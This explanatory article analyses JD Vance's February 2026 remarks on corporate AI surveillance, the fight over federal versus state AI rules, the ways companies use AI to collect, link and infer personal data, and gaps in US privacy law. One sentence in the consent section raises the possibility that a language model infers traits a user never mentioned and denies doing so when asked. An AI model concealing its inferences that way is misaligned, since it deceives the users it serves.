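# JD Vance's February 2026 warning about companies using AI to surveil Americans

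## What did Vance say about AI in the February 2026 interview?

On February 17, 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said in a Fox News interview that he worried about companies using artificial intelligence (AI) to surveil Americans. He also said he worried about invasions of privacy and political bias. He argued that the country would end up with one standard for regulating AI, and that it should not be California's.

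Vance's remarks were brief, but they bear on two current debates in American policy. One is about commercial surveillance, in which companies collect and analyze data about people for profit or to manage customers and workers. The other is about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules for AI.

Vance was 39 and had spent less than two years as Ohio's junior senator when he accepted the Republican nomination for vice president in July 2024, according to NPR's *Who is J.D. Vance?* (2024). He took office with President Donald Trump in January 2025. The job carries little formal power over policy. A vice president cannot sign or veto bills or issue executive orders. He presides over the Senate but votes there only to break a tie, as Vance did in his first week to confirm Pete Hegseth as defense secretary, according to the interviewer in CBS News' *Transcript* (2025).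 Vice presidents influence policy by advising the president, lobbying Congress and speaking in public. So nothing Vance told Fox News changed what any company may do. His words are evidence of the administration's thinking, or at least of what it wanted Fox's viewers to hear.

### The interview

Martha MacCallum interviewed Vance for *The Story with Martha MacCallum* at the network's New York studios on a Tuesday afternoon. The Daily Signal's *Vance Rejects Midterm Poll* (2026) gives the date and setting. Most of the interview was about topics other than AI. On Iran, Vance said the administration wanted a negotiated settlement but would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. On immigration, he blamed local Democrats for the chaos in Minneapolis, where two protesters had died in separate shootings. MacCallum also asked about 2028, and whether Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, were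 rivals for the presidency.

The sharpest exchange was over the midterm elections. MacCallum cited a Fox News poll from late January that showed Democrats leading Republicans 52% to 46%, and Vance replied that Fox had "the worst polling". (Democrats won the House and the Senate that November, according to PBS.) He then turned to the cost of living, saying that the average American had lost about $3,000 in take-home pay during the four years of the Biden administration and gained about $1,200 in the first year of Trump's.

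AI was a small part of the interview. The listing for *A Martha Maccallum Interview* (2025) on Fox Nation, the network's streaming service, gives the interview's length as 21 minutes. Vance's published remarks about AI come to roughly 150 words, or about a minute of speech. Even if MacCallum's questions and whatever reporters cut doubled that, AI would have taken up only about a tenth of the time. This is an estimate, but Fox's presentation of the interview is consistent with it. Fox News posted two clips, one titled for Vance's talk of "long term dividends" and the other for Iran, and neither clip's title or summary mentions AI. The streaming blurb doesn't mention it either. Only the podcast description, in Fox News Radio's *Vice President JD Vance & The Road To The Midterms*, does, and it mentions Vance's defence of national AI regulation but not surveillance.

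### What worried Vance, and what he left out

MEAWW's *‘The worst’: JD Vance takes aim at Fox News polling* (2026) gives the fullest account of Vance's answer on surveillance, but it omits MacCallum's question. The published quotations don't show whether Vance raised corporate surveillance himself or agreed that it was a concern after MacCallum suggested it. Raising it unprompted would be better evidence of his priorities.

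Vance began his answer with the line that made the headlines, "I worry about companies using artificial intelligence to surveil Americans." He then said he worried about invasions of privacy and, "a lot", about political bias, a consistent tilt towards one political side in what a search engine or AI model shows or says. The wording is reliable enough, since Market Realist's *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans* (2026) took the same lines from a Reuters report, and the two versions differ only by one "and".

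Vance used "a lot" only for his worry about bias, which was also the only worry he illustrated. He said Google's search results in 2020 and 2021 were "so biased in a left-wing direction" that he thought the bias "actually changed America's political system", and he did not want the same to happen with AI. The evidence for his claim about Google's results, and for the much larger claim about their effect on the country, is discussed later. He gave surveillance one sentence. A viewer who heard the whole answer could fairly have concluded that what troubled Vance most about AI companies was their politics.

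He closed by offering reassurance that AI was developing in a way that could bring "a lot of good prosperity" to Americans. He added that "right now, the White House is on top of it," but did not say how.

In the remarks that reporters published, Vance named only one company, Google. He brought it up for its search results and did not accuse it of spying on anyone. He did not cite a specific practice, such as tracking employees or selling location data, or mention a bill, an existing law, an agency that ought to act, or a deadline for action. His warning was about companies and did not address the government's own use of AI or of data that companies have gathered.

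These omissions probably don't mean much. People give short answers on television, and Vance was unlikely to go into the details of data protection just after arguing about polls and Iran. But "surveil" could cover a shop camera that recognises faces, an employer's software that scores keystrokes, or an advertiser's guess at who is pregnant, and these call for quite different rules. Vance committed to none of them, so it will be hard to say later whether the administration kept its word.

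### One standard, and whose

Vance's other remarks on AI concerned regulation. The Washington Times (2026) quoted these remarks but not his answer on surveillance, and MEAWW quoted only the answer on surveillance, so it is unclear which came first or whether one led to the other. Vance predicted that "eventually you're going to have some standard applied", either a federal one or "one state standard dominating". He said the worst outcome would be for "far-left California" to dominate "the entire AI regulatory map", and that Californians wanted this.

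Congress makes law for the whole country, and each state makes law for its own territory. A state can regulate much that Congress has left alone, but when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the Constitution gives the federal law priority. Lawyers call this preemption. Suppose California required employers to tell workers whenever software scored their performance, and Congress then barred states from regulating such software. California's law would not be repealed, but employers would no longer have to follow it. Congress can make a preemption clause as broad or narrow as it likes, and where the wording is unclear, judges decide how much state law still applies.

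An executive order is weaker than an act of Congress. It is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself repeal a state law. Trump had signed one on this subject two months before the interview, after attempts to get preemption through Congress fell short. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that the order directed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including money for broadband. These measures make a state law expensive to keep, which is about as far as a president can go alone. They did not stop the states, and in June Fortune (2026) reported that state lawmakers were returning with AI bills narrower than the earlier ones that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed.

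Congress therefore had yet to write the "federal standard" in Vance's prediction. Mollenkamp reported that a leader of the White House's AI strategy appeared before House lawmakers that winter and gave them few details of what the administration would recommend. Vance's alternative, a single state whose rules take over the country, could come about through a well-known mechanism. California's law does not bind anyone in Ohio, but few AI companies can afford to stay out of California, and building one product that satisfies the strictest large market is often cheaper than building a different one for each state. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described this pattern in April: California acts first, companies adapt to keep doing business there, and a gridlocked Congress leaves regulation to the states. Vance's forecast was reasonable,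 since according to Axios companies were likely to treat California's AI rules as a de facto national standard.

Calling that "the worst possible outcome" is a political judgement, and he offered less support for it. He did not identify a Californian rule he objected to or explain what harm it would do. His last sentence on the subject was that "we need to be a little bit safer there", and its meaning is unclear. In a discussion of AI, "safer" would normally suggest more protection against the technology, but because it followed a complaint about California, it reads more naturally as a call for caution about letting one state set everyone's rules.

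Vance had used this partisan framing elsewhere. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, he argued that preemption was needed to keep "progressive" states from controlling the future of AI. But on February 12, five days before the interview, the White House told legislators in Utah, a firmly Republican state, that it opposed an AI transparency bill there as "unfixable", according to a letter obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*. The article also carried reports that the White House had intervened in the Florida House against an AI bill of rights backed by Ron DeSantis, the state's Republican governor. Concern about far-left California does not obviously explain the opposition to Utah's bill. The better explanation is that the administration objected to state regulation of AI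 more generally, though not to all of it, and that California was the most useful example to give on Fox.

Some people who would welcome a strong federal law still want states to be free to act until it exists. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) quoted this view in March. If Congress blocks state laws before it passes privacy protections, people lose whatever protection from surveillance those laws gave them in the meantime. Vance did not say how his two concerns fit together.

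### How the press reported it

Most of the press skipped Vance's comments on AI. The Daily Beast and The Daily Signal led with the dispute over Fox's polling. Washington Examiner's *Vance denies rivalry with Rubio amid 2028 speculation* (2026) focused on the presidential race and did not mention AI. A week later, NBC News' *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism, seeking a contrast with Vance* used the interview as evidence of a split among Republicans, with DeSantis favoring state regulation and Vance backing the national approach that the industry preferred. The quotations support that reading well.

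Some of the coverage that led with surveillance made Vance's remarks seem more substantial than they were. Market Realist used the word "quietly" in its headline, which suggests that he had accused companies of concealment. It then cited a lawsuit accusing Google of using its Gemini AI to read users' private information, including their emails, as a sign that his comments "aren't far-fetched". The suit may well be relevant to the concern, but Market Realist supplied the example, and a quick reader could easily attribute it to Vance.

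The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that Vance described privacy violations and political bias as a challenge requiring stricter oversight and legislation, but none of the published quotations contains such a call. Okaz's English text is careless in places (it replaces the Chinese company DeepSeek with Google's DeepMind), but the Arabic text makes the same claim about Vance, so the claim is not a translation error.

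Vance wanted a federal standard but didn't specify whether it should be strict or lax. Someone at Okaz may have assumed he wanted tougher rules because he was also worried about companies. A month later, the White House was clearer about the standard it wanted when it published its National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress for AI legislation. The National Law Review reported that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

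## How can a company use AI to monitor people?

How much a "minimally burdensome" standard would leave unprotected depends on what companies can do with AI, which Vance didn't describe. Most commercial surveillance follows the same steps. A company collects data about people, combines it with data from elsewhere, infers things nobody told it, and acts on the result, perhaps by choosing an ad, a price or which shopper a guard should stop. Companies did all of this before AI, but AI has made parts of it far cheaper, especially the parts that used to require a person to read or watch something.

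### Collection

Businesses sold personal data before they had computers. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, traced the trade back to mail-order catalogs, whose customers had to send in their names, addresses and orders. By the late 1930s and 1940s, according to FTC staff, "mailing list houses" were compiling these details and selling them to retailers. According to a 1944 magazine article, brokers would rent out the names of dentists, ministers or left-handed golfers. Some of these firms compiled lists of people with particular diseases for sellers of worthless cures.

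Phones and websites now supply the details without anyone filling in a form. Many apps contain a software development kit, which is ready-made code from another company, and it can send the phone's location back to that company. The FTC alleged that a firm called Outlogic gathered locations this way from other companies' apps. It also alleged that another firm, Mobilewalla, collected data from real-time bidding, the auctions in which advertisers compete to show an ad to someone loading a page. The data included visits to health clinics and places of worship. FTC staff reported in their initial findings on pricing, also from January 2025, that online retailers can track a shopper's mouse movements and the products left unbought in a cart.

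Companies can track locations and purchases without AI, because ordinary databases have handled such records for decades. AI matters more for video, speech and free text, which databases handle badly. For example, somebody used to have to watch a shop's camera footage for it to be useful. Face recognition software can now do this instead, by converting each face into a set of numbers and comparing them with the faces on a list. In July, *Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores* (Yu, 2026) reported that some of the chain's shops around San Francisco use such software to spot people on retailers' watchlists. The shops disclose this on a small sign near the entrance.

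Employers can log keystrokes and capture screens without AI, but the recordings now also serve as AI training material. In April 2026, Fortune published a report that Meta would start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools. In August, it published an Associated Press story about workplace monitoring software that had passed workers' data to Facebook and a Russian search engine.

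Chatbots are the newest source, and people tell them a great deal. A search query is usually a few words long, but a chatbot conversation can run for pages and include the user's reasons for asking, uploaded files and voice recordings. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read, summarize and write, and developers want more text to train them on. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) do with their users' chats. The researchers, at Stanford University, gathered each company's main privacy policy, mostly as it stood in May 2025, and the policies and help pages linked from it. They coded these documents by hand, with categories drawn largely from California's privacy law.

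All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. Most left it to users to opt out, and some offered no way to do so.

King and colleagues worked from the companies' documents and did not inspect their systems, so the findings are about what the policies permit. Some policies will have changed since. A company that trains on a chat about a divorce wants a better model and need not keep a file on the person getting divorced, so training is not quite surveillance in the ordinary sense. But the company has to hold the chat in order to train on it, and could use the same chat for a file. Some developers have moved a little closer to keeping such files by letting chatbots remember names, locations and family members from one conversation to the next. Google and Meta also disclose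 that they may use data from their other products to train models or personalize a chatbot's replies. Chats can also leak through search engines. OpenAI let them index conversations that users had shared with other people, and removed the feature only after a public backlash.

### Combining the data

A single company usually sees only a small part of someone's life. For example, a pharmacy has a record of a person's pregnancy test, and a weather app has their home address. Data brokers buy, combine and sell personal data, usually about people who are not their customers, and can link the two records. If both files contain the same email address, phone number or advertising ID (a code that identifies a phone to advertisers), a database can merge them with one instruction. The data may pass through several companies first. According to the FTC, Outlogic bought location data from other brokers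 as well as collecting its own.

Companies that trade in data often remove the names and call the rest anonymous. Researchers showed long ago how little this can protect people, because nameless data can be linked back to the person it describes, a method known as re-identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history. Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone data. Very few people share both the place where a phone is kept overnight and the place where it is kept during the working day.

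These attacks needed data organized in tables, so people who posted under a pseudonym on a forum were fairly safe. Someone who mentioned a job, a dog and a home town over several years could in principle be identified, but an investigator had to spend hours reading the posts and checking candidates. Few people were worth that effort.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove this protection. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. They had a language model summarize each user's posts and take out names, links and handles. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 and gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

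For a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Software converted a summary of each account into numbers, with similar summaries placed close together, and picked out the 100 Hacker News accounts nearest to each LinkedIn profile. One language model chose the most likely of the 100, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence score. The researchers could accept only high-confidence answers, which reduced mistakes but left more accounts unmatched. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An updated version of the Netflix method found 0.1%, and the numerical search without a model to reason about the shortlist found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates.

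The results probably overstate how well the method works. People who link a forum account to their professional profile aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases even if the rate of successes doesn't. On a harder task, matching comments that the same Reddit users had left in different film communities, the system found only 2.8% of users at the 99% standard. It did much better with users who had written more. At a looser standard of 90%, it found 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both communities and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

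The researchers also tested the agent on real redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, with scientists about their use of AI. Based on a manual check of the matches, the agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. All these tests date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

Academics did the matching, not data brokers, so it remains only a possible commercial practice. The price, a dollar or more per person, may deter some companies for now. That is trivial for an employer vetting one applicant or a firm trying to unmask a critic, but it may be more than an advertiser would earn from knowing who wrote a film review.

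### Inference

Inference means working out something a person never disclosed, such as an illness or a political view, from other data about them. The FTC alleged that InMarket, another data broker, used people's locations to sort them into audiences such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy", which it then provided to advertisers. A simple rule could do much of this sorting, because a phone that is in a church most Sunday mornings probably belongs to a churchgoer.

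Inferring things from prose is harder, though researchers were predicting traits such as age and sex from people's writing well before the current models. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to guard against such inferences, says language models have made them more accurate, enabled them at a larger scale, and extended them to images. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple machine-learning models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. It suggests that large language models may do this better, which is plausible but extrapolated from the simpler models. According to *Beyond PII*, tools that remove names and cities from a text are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals the city.

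A company can also infer things about people who write nothing, because advertising platforms adapt the ads they deliver to the viewer's traits, and the ads can therefore reveal those traits. Chen (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, collected more than 435,000 showings of ads to 891 Facebook users and had off-the-shelf language models infer things about the users from the ads alone. The models' guesses at party preference, employment status and education were consistently better than guesses from census statistics. They were also at least as good as people's guesses, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost and in about a fiftieth of the time. Beating the census is a modest standard, and a model can do it while still being wrong about many individuals. But a company that could see the ads on someone's screen, such as the maker of a browser extension, could try this without Facebook's help.

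The price of monitoring has changed most. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about re-identification, since their models relied on clues a skilled investigator would also have recognized.

Suppose a company has an AI system read 10,000 tokens a day about each of a million people. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 10,000 of them are roughly 7,500 English words of messages, searches and receipts. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading all 10 billion tokens would cost $1,000 a day, or a tenth of a cent per person. Prices vary widely between models, but even at $1 per million tokens, the cost would be $10,000 a day, or one cent per person. A human reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each person's file, so the company would need about 62,500 people working eight-hour shifts to read the same material.

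The example covers only the cost of reading the data. The company would also have to obtain the data and pay for whatever the model wrote about it. More ambitious monitoring costs much more. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for an agent that searched the web, so a single pass over a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million at that rate. A company that wanted both kinds of monitoring would presumably skim everyone's data cheaply and run the expensive search only on the few people who looked interesting.

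### Ads and prices

Advertising is the most familiar use of the results, and InMarket's audience lists are a typical product. Personalized pricing has recently drawn more attention from regulators. Sellers did this before today's AI, sometimes with effects they probably did not intend. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for an online service depending on the customer's area. Angwin and colleagues found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered the higher prices, whatever their income. The company may simply have tested prices by neighborhood and kept the ones that people paid.

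AI could let companies set prices for smaller groups of customers, even for one person, but whether and how often companies do this is much less clear than the phrase "surveillance pricing" suggests. In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight firms that sell pricing tools and advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over information. In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings that the firms they examined had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops, and that the firms' tools could use a person's location, demographics and browsing. According to *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, some tools used total sales of goods such as eggs or halal meat to set prices for a group of stores, while others used an individual's browsing to decide whether to offer that person a promotion.

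Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set targeted prices. The evidence the FTC published was weaker than that. To protect trade secrets, it gave only hypothetical examples, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Even in that example, the parent pays the same price as everyone else for any given thermometer.

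Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who voted against publishing the findings, later became chair and closed the study. The FTC (2026) began another on October 28, 2026. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, quotes the agency as saying that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier one. The complaint is fair on the main point, because documents from the seller of a pricing tool don't show what any shopper paid, but it is harsh, since the staff did learn what the sellers offered and that hundreds of businesses were clients. The new orders went to nine companies that set prices themselves: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the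 law. The companies had 45 days to reply, until mid-December.

The best public experiment so far concerned one of the nine. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how three organizations recruited 437 people in September 2025 to shop on Instacart, a grocery delivery and pickup service. In each of five tests, the volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. After the researchers removed incomplete entries, 193 remained. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Where prices differed, the gap between lowest and highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%.

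The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw the higher prices, and found no meaningful link. This fits Instacart's statement that it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal data, reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Instacart stopped the tests that December.

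The experiment documented hidden price differences, but it did not show that prices were based on surveillance. It could have missed a small effect, since it had only 193 volunteers and they were not representative of the country. Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that the differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. That estimate assumes one household gets the more expensive basket every week and another gets the cheaper one. If the prices were random from week to week, most of the difference would average out.

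Random tests can still help a company personalize prices later, because the company learns from them how shoppers respond. Groundwork Collaborative says Instacart was able to use age, household income and purchase history as factors in its experiments. There is documentation of this capability, but not of Instacart using it to charge particular people more.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) describes the extent of the practice across the market as "not well understood". Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists some of the FTC's examples, including a delivery company that charges more to people who can't easily leave home and a grocer that charges a household more for milk because several children live there. The FTC offered both as illustrations and did not accuse any company of doing either.

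Personalized prices don't harm everyone. A seller that can guess who is short of money can offer that person a discount it would never offer all its customers, and some people then buy things they would otherwise have gone without. Insurers and lenders have to price by person because the risk differs between people. *What the FTC Should Want to Know About "Surveillance Pricing"*, published in August 2024 by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objected that the word "surveillance" prejudged the question, and argued that firms should stay free to choose their pricing strategies unless they collude or get their data illegally. The objection to the word has some force, given how little anyone had shown by then. The limited research the FTC cites suggests that personalized prices tend to raise profits, that some customers win and others lose, and that customers are less likely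 to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

### Pay and hiring

A company can apply the same techniques to its workers. Knowing the lowest wage a driver will accept is as useful to a ride-sharing company as knowing the highest fare a passenger will pay. The FTC's new inquiry therefore also covers pay. According to James, the agency says offers to drivers may depend on opaque formulas, which could include how drivers use their phones and which offers they have accepted before. These are still the regulator's suspicions, and the replies to its inquiry should show whether they are right.

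An employer could have a model read a job applicant's public posts and guess whether the applicant is pregnant or has a long illness, neither of which would appear on the application form. The studies of inference suggest this is technically plausible, but they tested models on research data and did not examine any employer's hiring.

### Security and false alarms

Security is perhaps the strongest reason companies have for monitoring people. A bank uses a customer's location and spending history when it blocks a card after purchases in two distant cities within an hour, and most customers are glad it does. Shops that use face recognition cite violence against their staff as well as theft as reasons for it. But a system that looks for a few people among very many will produce false alarms, and there can be more of them than people would expect from its accuracy figures.

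In another invented example, a shop's cameras record a million visits in a month, 500 of them by people on its watchlist. The software correctly flags 90% of those 500 visits and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The guards therefore receive 450 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 31% of the alerts are right. Most are false despite the low false-alert rate because ordinary visits far outnumber visits by people on the watchlist. If that rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alerts, and 82% of all alerts would be right.

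A real trial did much better than the invented shop. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, ran face recognition in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) counted 225,972,004 face scans and 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, about 69%. The other 534 amount to about one per 423,000 scans. The trial and the invented shop aren't strictly comparable, because many scans were repeats of the same person, and a single visit can produce several. The published counts also don't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

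To limit the harm from mistakes, the company had two trained staff members check each match and did not allow the images to go into training data, according to the NZ Herald. The system deleted 99.999% of the scanned faces within a minute. The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's privacy law and was effective at reducing harmful behavior, especially serious violence. But the commissioner could not be fully confident that the overseas software was as reliable for Māori and Pacific people, and so considered human checks essential. Without such checks, the invented shop would send its guards after about a thousand innocent visitors a month.

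### Consent

Companies also argue that people have agreed to this monitoring. Nobody has to install an app, join a loyalty program or tell a chatbot about a divorce, and customers often get a discount or a free, ad-funded service in return for their data. The argument is reasonable when the exchange is clear. For example, a shopper who uses a loyalty card to get a discount knows roughly what the shop will record.

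Consent is weaker when the terms are in documents that hardly anyone reads. King and colleagues found that OpenAI alone used at least six policies to govern users' chats. In a 2023 Pew Research survey cited by the FTC, 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies were doing with their data. Shops that use face recognition can put up a sign, but a customer with no other supermarket nearby has little choice but to shop there.

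Inference weakens the argument further, because people can only agree to what they know about. A person may accept that an app will record their phone's location without realizing that a broker could infer their religion from that data. *Hidden Signals in Language* raises the possibility that a language model could detect traits a user never mentioned and deny doing so if asked. Opting out of training, where a chatbot's developer allows it, doesn't by itself settle what the company may infer from the conversation.

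## What does US law already forbid companies to do?

The United States has no general privacy law that defines when a customer's consent is valid. Congress has written separate rules for particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and details about children. Outside those rules, federal law mostly lets a company use personal data as it likes if it doesn't mislead people about how it uses the data. Many states have stricter rules, so a company's duties depend heavily on where its customers live.

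### The missing federal law

The most serious attempt at a general law in 2026 was the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced on April 21. It would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale, targeted ads, and profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All* adds that companies would need consent before processing sensitive data, which includes religious beliefs and health diagnoses. These rights would apply to people as individuals or household members, not as employees, so the bill would do little about monitoring at work. It would also create a national register of data brokers, as Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act* explains.

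The bill would require companies to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said at the hearing in June that this would let businesses continue their current practices as long as they described them in a privacy policy that few people read. She was largely right about ordinary data, because a company that lists advertising among its purposes could collect whatever is reasonably necessary for advertising. The consent rule for sensitive data is stronger, but individuals could not sue under the bill, which would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

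The bill would also override related state laws, a disputed provision discussed later. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round*, judged that it deepened the divisions between the parties. Two earlier national privacy bills never reached a vote of the full House, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *SECURE Act*. The new bill was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). It will lapse when the Congress elected in November takes over in early January, and the current Congress is very unlikely to pass it before then.

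A children's privacy bill got further, passing the House in June, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators already opposed it as too weak on large technology companies. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

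Without a general privacy law, the FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Neither test is specific to AI or personal data, so the FTC can apply both to new technology without a new law from Congress.

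The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the clearest example involving AI surveillance. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality. The software produced thousands of false matches, and staff acting on them followed customers, called the police or searched people, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

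The FTC called this unfair. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, controlled the quality of the images or properly trained its staff. It also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 data security order. Rite Aid disputed the allegations about face recognition and said they concerned a pilot program it had ended more than three years earlier. It paid no fine, but it agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

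The FTC based its case on carelessness and did not argue that scanning shoppers' faces without their consent is illegal in itself. A shop with good software and trained staff, like the New Zealand supermarkets, would be much harder to accuse of unfairness, and no federal law generally forbids a private shop from scanning its customers.

The lack of a fine was also typical. The FTC usually can't impose one for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main shortcut for recovering customers' money in court. Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier order. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers can't sue under it.

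### Children and credit reports

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is stricter. It requires a website or app to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The FTC can seek fines for a first violation, and state attorneys general can sue too. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for years and failed to honor parents' requests to delete data.

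But the act applies only to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. It may not cover a chatbot for the general public if the developer doesn't know its users' ages, which gives the developer a reason not to find out. The protection also ends when a child turns 13.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that assemble information about someone's credit, character or way of living for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. These companies must let people see their files, investigate disputes and take reasonable steps to make their reports accurate. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to get a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. People can sue, and a company that willfully violates the act owes each person $100 to $1,000 even if they can't prove a loss.

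The act would probably apply to a vendor that used AI to compile a report on an applicant's character from online posts and sold it to an employer. It would probably not apply if the employer used its own model to read the same posts, since no outside company would have supplied a report. Other laws forbid employers to reject people for being pregnant or disabled, but an applicant who never learns that the employer used a model to infer either fact is unlikely to bring a case.

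Data brokers often say their files are for marketing and therefore fall outside the act. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees financial products, proposed a rule to bring many more brokers under the act. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under the Trump administration.

### Wiretapping

The Wiretap Act seems closest among federal laws to what Vance described. Congress wrote it in 1968 with telephone taps in mind and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. It forbids anyone to intentionally intercept the contents of a communication. A victim can sue, and a court can award $10,000 or more without proof of financial loss.

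For companies, the exceptions matter more than the rule. Someone who takes part in a conversation can record it, and an outsider can intercept it if one participant agrees. For example, an advertising company's code on a clinic's website can generally copy what visitors type without their knowledge if the clinic agrees, because the clinic is a participant. The exceptions don't cover an interception intended to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy, and plaintiffs often argue that this was the purpose.

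Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) describes how such a case can fail. Visitors to several food banks' websites alleged that embedded code sent a third party their addresses and their intention to seek food aid. Some said it also sent details of disability and financial hardship, which the third party used to target ads at them. The court dismissed the claims, partly because the visitors had consented, but gave them permission to amend.

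An article from The Conversation, quoted in beSpacific's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026), argues that courts have let companies "eviscerate" the Wiretap Act by claiming consent. That criticism is fair to the extent that some judges readily find consent in a privacy policy, but Congress wrote the rule that only one participant in a communication has to consent.

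California's own wiretap law requires consent from everyone in a conversation and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so lawyers have filed many suits there over website tracking. These suits can fail because a company can't eavesdrop on a message addressed to it. When a customer sued the clothing retailer Gap over tracking code in its marketing emails, the court held that Gap was a party to the messages, as Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses CIPA Suit Alleging Use of Email Marketing Pixels* (2025) reports.

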